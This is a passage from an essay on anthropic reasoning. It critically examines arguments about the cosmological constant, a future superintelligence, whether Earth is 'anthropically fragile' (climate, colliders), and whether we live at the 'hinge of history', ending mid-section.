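Selection might explain the value of the cosmological constant, since a universe where it was much larger would form no galaxies. Physicists who use this argument usually imagine many universes with different constants and weight each by the number of galaxies it forms, as a stand-in for the number of observers. Some of these physicists find a typical value close to the one we measure.

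Trotta and Starkman, in *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, ask what exactly this is supposed to count. Do the ancient Egyptians count as separate observers from us, or is a whole civilisation a single observer? They try a different weight, the greatest number of observations that a civilisation could ever make. A universe with a positive cosmological constant never cools below a certain temperature, which is lower the smaller the constant is. An observation costs energy in proportion to the temperature, so the greatest possible number is

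energy the civilisation can collect ÷ energy that one observation costs at the lowest temperature

A small constant increases the first quantity and decreases the second. If capable civilisations appear when a universe is as old as ours, and are rare enough not to compete for energy, the probability of observing a constant at least as large as ours is about 9 in a million. If they take ten times as long to appear, the probability is about 4 in a trillion.

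Trotta and Starkman argue that physics and probability theory give no reason to prefer weighting by galaxies, and that selection cannot explain the constant until somebody finds such a reason. They do not claim that their own weighting is correct, and it is rather generous, since it counts looking up an old measurement as another observation. SIA would provide a reason of sorts, because it counts only observers in our situation and so would exclude the vast number of observations in the cold, distant future. The dispute concerns only why the constant is small. The physical result that a much larger constant would have prevented galaxies holds no matter who counts as an observer.

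Other animals present a similar difficulty. If mice and birds have some consciousness, humans are a small minority of the conscious beings on Earth, and a random observer would almost certainly not be human. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, deals with this by weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, so a human moment counts for much more than a mouse's. His reference class includes all conscious beings anywhere at any time.

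He then considers an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If anybody builds one, he argues, many will probably follow, and such large minds would soon account for most of the experience there will ever be. We should then expect to be among them. Since we are not, he concludes that we will probably never create one. For example, if human minds would have nearly all experience without these AIs, and the AIs would have 999 times as much as humans, then a random moment of experience has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being human if the AIs exist. Finding that we are human therefore changes even odds on whether such AIs will exist to 1,000 to 1 against.

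Pereira considers several ways the argument could fail. The AIs might not be conscious, there might be few of them, or most computing power might go into simulating modest minds like ours. He thinks none of these is likely enough to defeat the argument. He also admits that nobody knows whether human experience outweighs that of all other animals. This is a serious gap because he introduced the weighting to make humans typical. If human experience doesn't outweigh the rest, the assumption that we are typical already fails on Earth.

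Pereira borrows an example from Leslie to defend sampling across time. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand do in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one. Lacki accepts the bet but denies that it resembles the doomsday argument. Everyone in the example knows that both groups exist and is unsure only which one they belong to. In Pereira's argument, as in Leslie's, the doubt is whether the later group will ever exist, and a bet about one's place in a known history can't settle that.

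The argument also depends on the choices described above. If the reference class contains only human beings, superintelligent AI is irrelevant to the argument. Under SIA, the size of a future full of large minds raises its probability by as much as the argument then lowers it. A reader who accepts all of Pereira's assumptions would also find it almost impossible to learn that the conclusion was wrong. If the AIs would have 10<sup>20</sup> times our experience, the argument would outweigh any evidence of progress that engineers could show this reader until they switched one on.

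Pereira says that his argument does not identify any obstacle to superintelligence. Superintelligence may be much harder to build than people imagine, in which case its absence is robust. Or most civilisations may destroy themselves just before they build it, each through a different accident that a small change would have prevented. We would be equally unlikely to find ourselves among superintelligent minds in either case, so the argument gives no reason to think the outcome is sensitive to small changes rather than robust.

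## Does selection mean that a small action could now cause a catastrophe?

A world that was lucky in the past need not be fragile now, since the danger may have passed. But Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that the kind of luck that let life survive on Earth probably did leave it fragile. He uses "anthropic fragility" for the claim that selection makes it more likely that small human actions could trigger an overdue catastrophe. He compares the Earth to a toy balloon that should have burst long ago. People living on its surface have never seen a balloon burst, so they don't know what a pin would do. He had already used this comparison to warn about global warming and deep drilling in *Why antropic principle stops to defend us*, an earlier version of which appeared in Russian in 2007.

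The argument has five premises:

1. Some type of catastrophe sterilises most planets like Earth, and Earth has escaped it by luck.
2. Because of the anthropic shadow, we can't learn from the Earth's past how likely this catastrophe is.
3. The danger grows with some quantity that builds up slowly, like the pressure in a balloon, and above a certain threshold the catastrophe becomes inevitable or much more likely.
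4. Since the catastrophe is overdue, the quantity is already near the threshold.
5. People can push it over, without knowing where the threshold is.

Turchin distinguishes two ways a small action could cause a catastrophe. It could add to a pressure that is already high, like blowing more air into a full balloon, or it could be something that has never happened before, like pricking the balloon. Carbon dioxide emissions could work in both ways, because they raise the temperature and may raise it faster than any natural warming did.

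The second premise is doubtful, since Thomas gives reason to think that the record is a fair guide to past dangers once we count our survival as evidence. But the later premises raise the separate question of whether past luck would make the world fragile even if we knew we had been lucky.

### A reactor in the Earth's core

Turchin's toy example is a natural nuclear reactor at the centre of the Earth. Suppose that every planet like ours has one, that it explodes at random, and that the explosion would destroy and replace the planet's whole surface. If the half-life is 100 million years, half of the remaining planets lose their surface every 100 million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so it has lasted 45 half-lives. The probability of that was 1 in 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 1 in 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The Earth's chance of lasting another 100 million years is still 1 in 2.

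| Half-life | Half-lives so far | Chance of lasting 4.5 billion years | Chance of an explosion in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 4.5 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 14 million |
| 200 million years | 22.5 | 1 in 5.9 million | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 100 million years | 45 | 1 in 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 10 million years | 450 | about 1 in 10<sup>135</sup> | 1 in 140,000 |

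Between the first row and the last, the chance of having survived falls by a factor of about 10<sup>134</sup>, but the danger in the next century rises only a hundredfold. So even if we have had an enormous amount of hidden luck, we would still have millions of years left. Turchin does not think that natural explosions of this kind should worry us much, but he worries that somebody might set off the reactor. Russian scientists have proposed a nuclear-powered capsule that would melt its way into the Earth. He doubts that a real one would reach the core, but in the toy example it could trigger the explosion.

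However, the table gives no reason to think that the reactor is easy to set off. If the reactor has a constant half-life, it is no more likely to go off soon because it is old, just as a uranium atom that has lasted 4.5 billion years is no closer to decay than one that formed yesterday. To conclude that the reactor is fragile, Turchin has to add the assumption that it has been accumulating fuel all this time.

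For dangers of that sort, Turchin uses the example of a 90-year-old man who lives alone on an island and does not know how long people live. Going by his own past, the man might expect another 90 years. But if ages at death follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, he has only an even chance of living about four more. At 100 he would have an even chance of living about three more years, and at 110, an age only one person in 740 reaches, about two. He has also become frail. He could once jump safely from a height of four metres, and Turchin supposes that a fall of 40 centimetres might now kill him. From such examples, Turchin derives a rule of thumb that if a catastrophe is overdue, both the time left and the push needed to cause it are about a tenth of what they would otherwise seem.

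The old man is frail because people age, which we know from watching other people. His long life is no evidence that he ages quickly. If some people aged quickly and others slowly, most of those who reached 90 would be people who aged slowly.

### The safer universe

Turchin credits Stuart Armstrong with a similar objection based on SIA. Imagine two universes that begin with the same number of planets like Earth. Reactors destroy half the remaining planets every 100 million years in one universe and every 200 million years in the other. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe has 2<sup>22.5</sup>, or about 5.9 million, times as many surviving planets. (Turchin mistakenly gives 500 million.) Under SIA, you should favour the safer universe by that factor. Ordinary updating gives the same factor, because your planet was 5.9 million times as likely to survive there.

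Turchin replies that there may be no safer universe with observers in it. Whatever makes a planet habitable may also bring some dangers. A giant impact probably created the Moon, comets may have brought water, and another impact cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs. If every habitable planet needs asteroids, every observer faces a baseline risk of an impact, which SIA cannot rule out.

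This is correct but limited. SIA only moves credence between hypotheses that one considers possible, so it cannot favour safe habitable planets if there are none. But in that case we would learn of the danger from planetary science, by finding out what life needs, and our survival would still be evidence that the risk is at the low end of what the science allows. Turchin's asteroid example also supports his argument less than he suggests. Life may have needed impacts early on, but that does not mean many large asteroids are still on their way, and astronomers can look for them.

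He also points out that dangerous planets may produce most observers because there are more of them. Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving and ten planets are sure to survive. We should expect 100 of the dangerous planets to survive along with the ten safe ones, so a typical observer lives on a dangerous planet that survived by luck. The arithmetic is correct, but survival still makes it more likely that our planet is a safe one. The odds against that were 1,000 to 1 before we took survival into account and are 10 to 1 afterwards. Turchin's conclusion therefore requires independent evidence that dangerous planets vastly outnumber safe ones to begin with.

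Turchin looks for such evidence in the hard steps of evolution. He suggests that if we were as lucky there as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think likely, we were probably about as lucky in avoiding disasters, just as a man with an expensive house probably has an expensive car. In one rough estimate, he assumes that a single star out of 10<sup>20</sup> produced a civilisation and attributes half of the luck, a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>, to avoiding disasters, though the equal split is a guess. Over four billion years, that would mean an event with a 50 per cent chance of extinction every 120 million years.

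The hard-steps model on which he relies actually counts against such a high rate. In that model, the chance that the last of n steps happens around time t grows as t<sup>n−1</sup>. If disasters with a half-life h can also sterilise the planet, the chance that observers appear around time t is proportional to

t<sup>n−1</sup> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

With four steps and a half-life of 100 million years, observers would appear after about 600 million years on average. Only about one in six billion would find that their planet had taken as long as ours. Turchin says that this reasoning does not apply to the Earth, because we have no evidence that life here could have evolved faster. He may be right if, for instance, every planet must wait billions of years for oxygen. But such a wait would make hard steps unnecessary, and he would lose his reason for thinking that we had been so lucky.

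### A damaged plane and a tank that was never hit

Even great luck leaves a survivor fragile only in some cases. Turchin's example is a warplane full of holes. It has flown well enough so far, but a sharp turn could break it apart while it is still in the air. The holes no longer matter once it is back at its base. A commenter on his argument contrasted the plane with a tank that survived a dozen battles in which it should have been destroyed, because every shot happened to miss. The tank was as lucky as the plane, but it is in perfect condition and has the same prospects in the next battle as any other tank.

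Whether selection supports the idea that the world is fragile therefore depends on how we escaped. If the danger gradually weakens something, as a build-up of fuel or pressure might, a lucky survivor may be close to failure. But if the danger consists of separate blows that happened to miss, they have not weakened the survivor, just as in the tank example. Asteroids and exploding stars are dangers of this second kind, so the Earth is no weaker for having avoided a giant asteroid in the last billion years.

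People must also be able to affect the danger. Turchin therefore excludes gamma-ray bursts, which can sterilise planets from a thousand light years away, and asteroid impacts, except where people try to deflect an asteroid. Vast eruptions of lava fit his argument better because the energy for them may build up underground, but he thinks drilling is unlikely to set one off now. His main candidate is the climate, because carbon dioxide and heat can accumulate and people are adding to both.

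### Planets with random climates

The Sun now heats the Earth about 30 per cent more strongly than it did when the Earth was young, yet there seems to have been liquid water somewhere on the surface for three or four billion years. Most researchers attribute this to a natural thermostat; for example, rocks may remove carbon dioxide from the air faster when it is warm. In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell (2020) used a simulation to ask whether luck was also involved.

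He generated 100,000 planets, each described only by its surface temperature. For each planet, he drew random rates of warming or cooling at up to 20 temperatures between −10 and 60 °C and interpolated between them. By chance, these rates tended to stabilize the temperature on some planets, while other planets tended to freeze or overheat. He added a slow trend to represent changes such as a brightening star, and ran each planet 100 times for up to three billion years. Each run had a new starting temperature and new random shocks, which represented events such as eruptions and impacts. A full run included on average about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C. A planet failed as soon as its temperature left the habitable range.

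Only 8,710 planets lasted the full time at least once, and just one did so in all 100 runs. Of those planets, about 8,000 succeeded in fewer than 50 runs and about 4,500 in fewer than ten, according to the University of Southampton (2020), where Tyrrell works. Every planet would have succeeded always or never if only the thermostat mattered, and all would have had the same success rate if only luck mattered. Tyrrell found something in between, and the same was true in all 37 variants of the model he tried. He concludes that the Earth's long habitability was probably not inevitable, and that different eruptions or impacts could have ended it.

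Turchin takes the median success rate, about 10 per cent, as a measure of our luck. But this median is for planets that succeeded at least once in 100 runs, and it gives a planet that succeeded once as much weight as one that succeeded 60 times. That would suit us if we knew only that some run of our planet had survived, but we know that this particular run did. Counting by runs gives the survivors a much higher success rate. Only 1.45 per cent of all runs succeeded, but planets that succeeded in their first run had on average a 39 per cent chance of succeeding in a second. A planet's survival is therefore strong evidence that it has a good thermostat.

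The second runs started afresh, so they do not show how close a planet was to the edge when its first run ended. The slow trend could have brought some survivors close to it. But a planet in the model receives an instantaneous shock of around 2 °C about every 250,000 years. If 2 °C of warming could start a runaway, the planet would probably not last long in that condition, so few survivors should be in it at any given time.

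These figures don't apply directly to the Earth. Tyrrell chose random feedbacks because nobody knows which feedbacks are typical of planets, and he notes that real feedbacks may lean towards stability, since a hotter planet radiates more heat. His success rates also differ greatly between variants of the model. He does defend the result that both luck and the thermostat mattered.

Selection may also have favoured lasting advantages. The earth scientist David Waltham studied Milankovitch cycles, the slow, regular changes in a planet's orbit and tilt that help drive ice ages. In work from 2011 quoted in *Earth Is Not Random*, he compared the Earth and the Solar System with artificial alternatives in three ways and found each time that ours had unusually slow cycles. He put the probability that all three results were due to chance below 1 in 100,000 and inferred that selection had favoured a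 stable climate. In *Is Earth Special?*, Waltham discusses oceans, magnetism, plate tectonics and a large moon as other features that observers may need and most planets may lack.

How unusual our orbit looks depends on which alternatives we compare it with. *Quantifying the Influence of Jupiter on the Earth’s Orbital Cycles* (2019) describes simulations that changed Jupiter's orbit but kept the other planets' starting orbits the same. The Earth's actual cycles are in the middle of the simulated range, in both size and speed. But if Waltham is right, our luck consisted of getting a calm orbit, which we still have, so a planet selected in this way would be more robust than most.

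### How much warming would be enough?

Turchin fears that global warming could lead to a moist greenhouse, a much hotter climate in which water vapour traps heat. He cites a 2016 simulation of a water-covered planet that had a second fairly stable climate with an average temperature of 57 °C, compared with about 15 °C on Earth today. In a runaway greenhouse, which is worse, the oceans would evaporate and the surface would reach about 1,400 kelvin. The brightening Sun will probably cause this anyway in a billion years or two.

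He cites published estimates that starting such a transition would take about 3,400, 10,000 or 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. He says the level would reach about 1,000 by the end of this century in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's worst scenario, and agrees that this would not be enough by these estimates. The margin is uncertain, because other gases and changes in clouds could add to the warming. He quotes a 2012 review by Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson, who thought that carbon dioxide emissions alone probably could not cause a moist greenhouse, but could not completely rule out a human-caused shift to a much warmer climate.

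Turchin uses his rule of thumb to lower the threshold. The Earth has been 15 °C warmer than now without a runaway, and he puts the moist greenhouse at about 45 °C above today's temperature, so the tipping point would seem to lie between the two. He divides by ten and gets 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which we could reach this century. If the shadow were stronger, he would divide by a hundred, and the Earth would already have passed the threshold.

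No climate calculation supports this division. It assumes that a planet loses resilience in proportion to its remaining time, as the old man supposedly does, and the result depends on which quantity is divided. The estimated threshold is 10,000 parts per million, and the pre-industrial level was 280. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming, dividing the warming by ten would put the threshold at about 400 parts per million, a level the atmosphere passed about a decade ago. Dividing the added carbon dioxide by ten would instead put it at about 1,250.

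The Earth's past is better evidence. About 55 million years ago, during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), the temperature jumped by about 8 °C, or more by some estimates, and later returned to normal. Turchin replies that the PETM may have had a 99 per cent chance of causing runaway warming, and that we could only have observed the lucky outcome. But if we had first considered a 99 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance equally likely, the absence of runaway warming would make the 1 per cent chance 99 times as likely as the other.

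Turchin has better reasons to doubt that the PETM is a safe guide. By some estimates, the seabed and frozen ground now hold ten times as much methane as they did then. Methane does not stay in the air for long, so a fast release produces a higher concentration than a slow one, and people are warming the planet quickly. Turchin acknowledges that scientists disagree about how dangerous this is. These physical differences would matter just as much if no planet had ever lost its life to runaway warming.

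Turchin adds that intelligence tends to evolve when the climate is unstable, because adaptable animals then do better than specialised ones. If so, observers should expect to find themselves in a world that is close to its end. The ice ages may well have favoured intelligence. But the climate has swung between cold and warm many times over the past few million years and has come back each time, so it is not obviously close to a permanent change.

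Even if the Earth is fragile, we would not know which actions to avoid. As Turchin says, the pilots of a damaged plane may know that it is fragile without knowing whether climbing, turning or landing will break it. He recommends cutting emissions and studying emergency measures, and says that the only one available at short notice is to use nuclear weapons to cool the planet by starting huge forest fires or volcanic eruptions. That would be an unprecedented shock to a system he believes is fragile. He also warns that efforts to stop warming could bring on an early ice age. We can make use of the sensitivity he describes only if climate scientists can work out which changes are dangerous.

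### Colliders

Turchin's example of an unprecedented action is running a particle collider. People have worried that a collider might trigger vacuum decay, create a small black hole that slowly consumes the Earth, or produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have hit the atmosphere at very high energies for billions of years and we are still here, but Turchin objects that we could not have observed any other outcome.

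Physicists have a reply that does not depend on our survival. Arnon Dar and colleagues argued in 1999 that if such collisions were dangerous, we would see other stars and planets suddenly collapse. This argument covers black holes and strangelets, but not vacuum decay, which we could not watch from a distance. Adrian Kent pointed out that because a collider fires two beams at each other, what it creates may be almost at rest relative to the Earth, whereas the products of a cosmic ray collision keep moving at close to the speed of light. A slow black hole would have more time to absorb matter and grow.

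Kent's point would apply to a physicist on Mars as much as to one on Earth. If collider collisions are like natural ones in every way that matters, billions of years of cosmic rays are good evidence that the collider collisions are safe. If they differ in some important way, the natural record does not cover them, whether or not a selection effect has biased it. Either way, the anthropic shadow does not make the experiment more dangerous.

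The Large Hadron Collider's safe operation so far is also evidence against a high risk. Turchin concedes that if the collider had a high probability of causing vacuum decay, it would be surprising to find ourselves alive after it had run for about ten years. If the chance of disaster had been 50% each year, the chance of surviving all ten years would have been about one in a thousand.

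## Is it suspicious to find ourselves at an unusually influential time?

Many people believe that small actions today could decide humanity's future, and most of them believe it because of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, not because of an anthropic argument. The philosopher William MacAskill uses anthropic reasoning to challenge this belief. He argues that if history will contain vastly more people than have lived so far, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be among the few who can decide how it goes, so we should suspect we are mistaken.

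MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, starts from Derek Parfit's 2011 remark that "We live during the hinge of history." He describes two views that could support it. On the Time of Perils view, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so, and the danger will fall if we survive this period. MacAskill associates the second view, Value Lock-In, with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. On this view, someone may soon build a machine far more intelligent than people, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, will determine the rest of history.

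Large outcomes are sensitive to fine details on both views, but MacAskill's notion of influence requires more than sensitivity. His measure of a time's influence is close to leverage. It is how much expected good a person could do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. A hunter-gatherer whose choice of valley decided the whole future of the species would not count as influential, because she could not have known what depended on her choice. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would count as influential even if he did nothing.

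He chose this definition because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a sum grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so he sees a strong case for saving unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

### A random person in a vast history

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He uses SSA to set the prior. A random member of a population of n people has an m/n chance of being among the m most influential, just as a random person in Britain has a 1,000 in 66.4 million chance of being among its thousand strongest. With a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With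 only a hundred trillion, it is 1 in 100 million.

Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would require evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill wrote that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. He wrote that the arguments about AI and engineered pandemics were informal and that few outsiders had examined them in depth. He could not see how they would provide a factor of millions.

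We often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the order you see had a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet you believe you saw it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you doubt that anyone shuffled them, because that order, unlike a jumbled one, has another explanation that makes it likely. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history resembles the perfect order, because poor reasoning would often lead people to it. Events around us look larger than distant ones, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to crush the feudal lords and called the opportunity "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

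MacAskill gave a numerical example in an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If people living at the most influential time would certainly see apparent evidence that they were, and people in one in a hundred other centuries would see it too, then such evidence favours the claim by 100 to 1. That is enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He considers one in a hundred a conservative figure, given how momentous the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars must have seemed to those who lived through them.

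### The average of 1/N

In his 2019 post, MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. The expected number of centuries is then at least a million, so he set the prior probability of living in the most influential one at 1 in a million. Commenters objected, and he added a correction in March 2020. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) explains what is wrong with this kind of calculation.

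Let N be the number of people who will ever live. Under SSA, if N is n, your chance of being the single most influential person is 1/n. If you don't know N, you have to average this chance over the possible values:

sum over all n of (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The 2019 calculation in effect used 1/E(N), which can be a very different number. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and a 90 per cent chance that 10<sup>20</sup> will.

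| History | Probability | People ever (N) | Contribution to E(N) | Contribution to E(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Long | 0.9 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> |
| Total | 1 | | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

The correct prior is 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, while 1/E(N) is about 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is 45 million times smaller. Almost all of the chance of being the most influential person comes from the short history, even though the long one accounts for almost all of the expected population.

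Mogensen also objects to MacAskill's wording of the claim. If we knew that an astronomical number of people would live after us, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. But Parfit meant a time when our survival is in doubt. Mogensen therefore suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. He then assigns a 10 per cent chance to the present generation of 7.7 billion being the last. On those numbers, the prior chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

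Mogensen is right about what Parfit meant, but his calculation doesn't make it any likelier that we can influence a long future. In the example, nearly all of the 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> comes from the short history, in which the most influential person ever belongs to a species that soon died out. If the history is long, the chance is still 10<sup>−20</sup>. By the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, someone who learned only that he was the most influential person ever would have to favour the short history by about 55 million to 1. MacAskill's revised argument relies only on the claim that we are unlikely to be both part of a vast history and among its most influential members. It makes no claim about how long humanity will last.

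### We already know that we are early

SSA assumes that you are placed at random in history, but not that influence is. MacAskill's m/n is the right probability for someone who has no idea when he lives. If appearances are not deceptive, we do know when we live, and people born early may have more influence than people born late.

Suppose 10<sup>20</sup> people will ever live, and consider the ten billion most influential, which is about as many as might be alive in one century. A random person has a 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> chance of being one of them, and a 1 in 10<sup>9</sup> chance of being among the first hundred billion people. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the most influential ten billion all come from the first hundred billion, and that otherwise none of them do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an early person is one of the most influential is

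0.3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−9</sup> = 0.03

Learning that one is early raises the chance from one in ten billion to 3 per cent, a factor of 300 million. That exceeds the factor of 10 million that MacAskill thought we could not find. It comes from the undisputed fact that we seem to live on a single planet, with only about a hundred billion people before us.

Some of MacAskill's critics conclude that we should be surprised by how early we live. If the future is long, being born so near the start is an enormous coincidence, but given that we were, being influential takes little more. Neither SSA nor SIA adds a further penalty against our being influential. Two histories of 10<sup>20</sup> people could have the same beginning, with early people settling the outcome in one and later people settling it in the other. Both contain the same number of people in our situation and the same number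 in total, so both rules leave the odds between them unchanged. The 30 per cent has to come from ordinary reasoning about how history works.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect influence to come early in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, and either would leave later people with nothing to decide. Laplace's rule of succession applies if such an event has the same unknown chance in every century and every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is then 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 2,002 for the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*. Ord prefers to count lives instead of centuries. Since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, his estimate is about 5 per cent,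 or half that with a slightly different prior.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. It would give the first person a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether one starts counting at the Industrial Revolution, the first humans or the first mammals. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an event at one time rules out the same event later.

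He also conceded a more serious difficulty. Counted in centuries, Laplace's rule implies that humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without such an event. Someone who had also considered a constant risk of one in a million per century should by now favour that hypothesis over Laplace's rule by about 2,000 to 1. So I don't put much weight on the 5 per cent. But Ord's more general point, that influence should tend to decline if a single event can end it, does not depend on the rule. MacAskill agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but thinks Ord's prior declines too steeply.

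MacAskill also argues that influence increases with time. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He would have had little idea how to improve the distant future, and would have done better to pass his money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the idea of nuclear winter. Since knowledge will presumably keep growing, MacAskill expects later people to make better use of resources than we can.

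Mogensen points out that this argument implies that we are the most influential people so far. If at least 100 billion people have lived, SSA gives at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential, so by MacAskill's own standard we should be suspicious. Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, but seems to count trying to change a society's values as spending.

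Even a rising trend would not settle whether to spend now or save. Suppose that in every year since 1600, a pound invested has done exactly as much good as a pound spent, and both have steadily done more. Spending would have become more effective every year, but nobody would ever have had a reason to save instead.

The trend may not always have been upward. A commenter on the 2019 post thinks 1960 may have been a much better time than now to work on preventing extinction, because Alan Turing and other pioneers had already raised the dangers of AI and hardly anyone was working on them. The trend would also end if humanity died out, leaving no wiser successors to receive the savings.

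### The leverage penalty

MacAskill's prior makes great influence less likely the more people there are. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a more general rule of this type, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty, in response to a puzzle from Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars and claims he will use powers from outside our universe to save an enormous number of lives. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can always name a larger number. A few symbols can express an unimaginably large number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the complexity of the claim. If your doubt depends only on how complicated his story is, you should pay once he names a large enough number.

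Hanson replied that few people can ever control the fate of a great many others. Suppose that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one outcome, and that at most ten such outcomes can settle a person's fate. A randomly chosen individual then has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for the fate of X people. If the stranger promises to save ten times as many lives, his promise becomes ten times less credible, so the expected number of lives saved does not grow.

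In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects that anyone who applied this penalty would have to reject very strong evidence. He imagines that the stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup>) and then opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers. You would still have to refuse, because no experience could overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience.

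In the same story, a physicist finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy. If they are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and whether those people ever exist may depend on us. The penalty would make you reject her equations because they give us too much leverage.

Yudkowsky shows that the problem is much smaller for the universe as we know it. He supposes that the future could hold about 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have lived so far. The penalty then gives us a prior of about 10<sup>−68</sup>. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Ordinary experience can therefore convince you that you are a human on Earth rather than one of the far more numerous people of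 the future, just as our early date supplied most of the evidence in the example above. Yudkowsky ends up accepting both the leverage penalty and a complexity penalty because he can find no better prior, though he still finds the resulting state of mind odd.

Whether the penalty is right depends on the anthropic rule. If the reference class includes the people whose fate is at stake, SSA produces the penalty by dividing by the size of that class, which SIA does not do. The physicist's equations do not change how many people are in our situation today, so someone who uses SIA can judge the equations on the evidence. But under SIA the stranger's promise also no longer becomes less credible in proportion to the number of lives, so someone who uses it loses Hanson's answer and needs another reason not to pay.

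### Simulated turning points

Our time might also look pivotal because someone is simulating it. MacAskill suggested in a 2019 post that if our descendants can simulate the past, they will probably simulate its most important period more than any other. Historians similarly study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. People who seem to live at the hinge of history would then be more likely to be simulated than people who seem to live at a quiet time.

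For example, suppose our descendants run 999 simulations of the hinge and nine of some quieter century, each with as many people as the original. If no one can tell whether they are simulated, those who seem to live at the hinge should think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are in the original. Those who seem to live in the quieter century should put the chance at 1 in 10.

This explanation works only if a computer can produce experiences like ours and some civilisation has enough computing power to do so on a large scale. That civilisation must also choose to simulate whole conscious people, even though it might learn what it wants to know from a cruder model. And we must be unable to tell from anything we observe whether we are simulated. The explanation is also weaker the more dangerous the hinge is, because a civilisation that dies at its hinge leaves no descendants to simulate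 it.

Carlsmith argues that we should be highly confident that at least one of two things is true: either simulated beings of certain types do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated ourselves. He distinguishes arguments that rely on empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations will have, from arguments that do not, and considers the second kind stronger. One reason to avoid relying on estimates of computing power is that we base them on the physics of the world around us, and if that world is simulated, its physics may be no guide to computers outside the simulation.

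Carlsmith finds the arguments without such assumptions forceful, though they raise their own complications. He also thinks that simulation arguments cast doubt on the idea that we are very early members of a civilisation that will one day fill the reachable universe with life. That affects the calculation about early people, which assumed that we live when we appear to.

But even if we are in a simulation of a hinge, history may still be finely balanced. Real people may have lived through the period that ours imitates, and they would have had the influence that we only seem to have. Or the simulators may have invented the period, in which case we can learn little about their history from ours. MacAskill is reluctant to move far towards the simulation hypothesis, and prefers the more mundane explanation that some of the arguments for a hinge are not very strong. Someone who accepts the simulation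 hypothesis might still act as if they were not simulated, because the original people's choices affect so many more lives.

### What growth and AI add

Hunter-gatherers lived earlier than we do, so living early can't alone show that the present is the influential time. In his revised paper, MacAskill thinks two facts that set the present apart from most of the past or future should both make us considerably more confident that we are influential.

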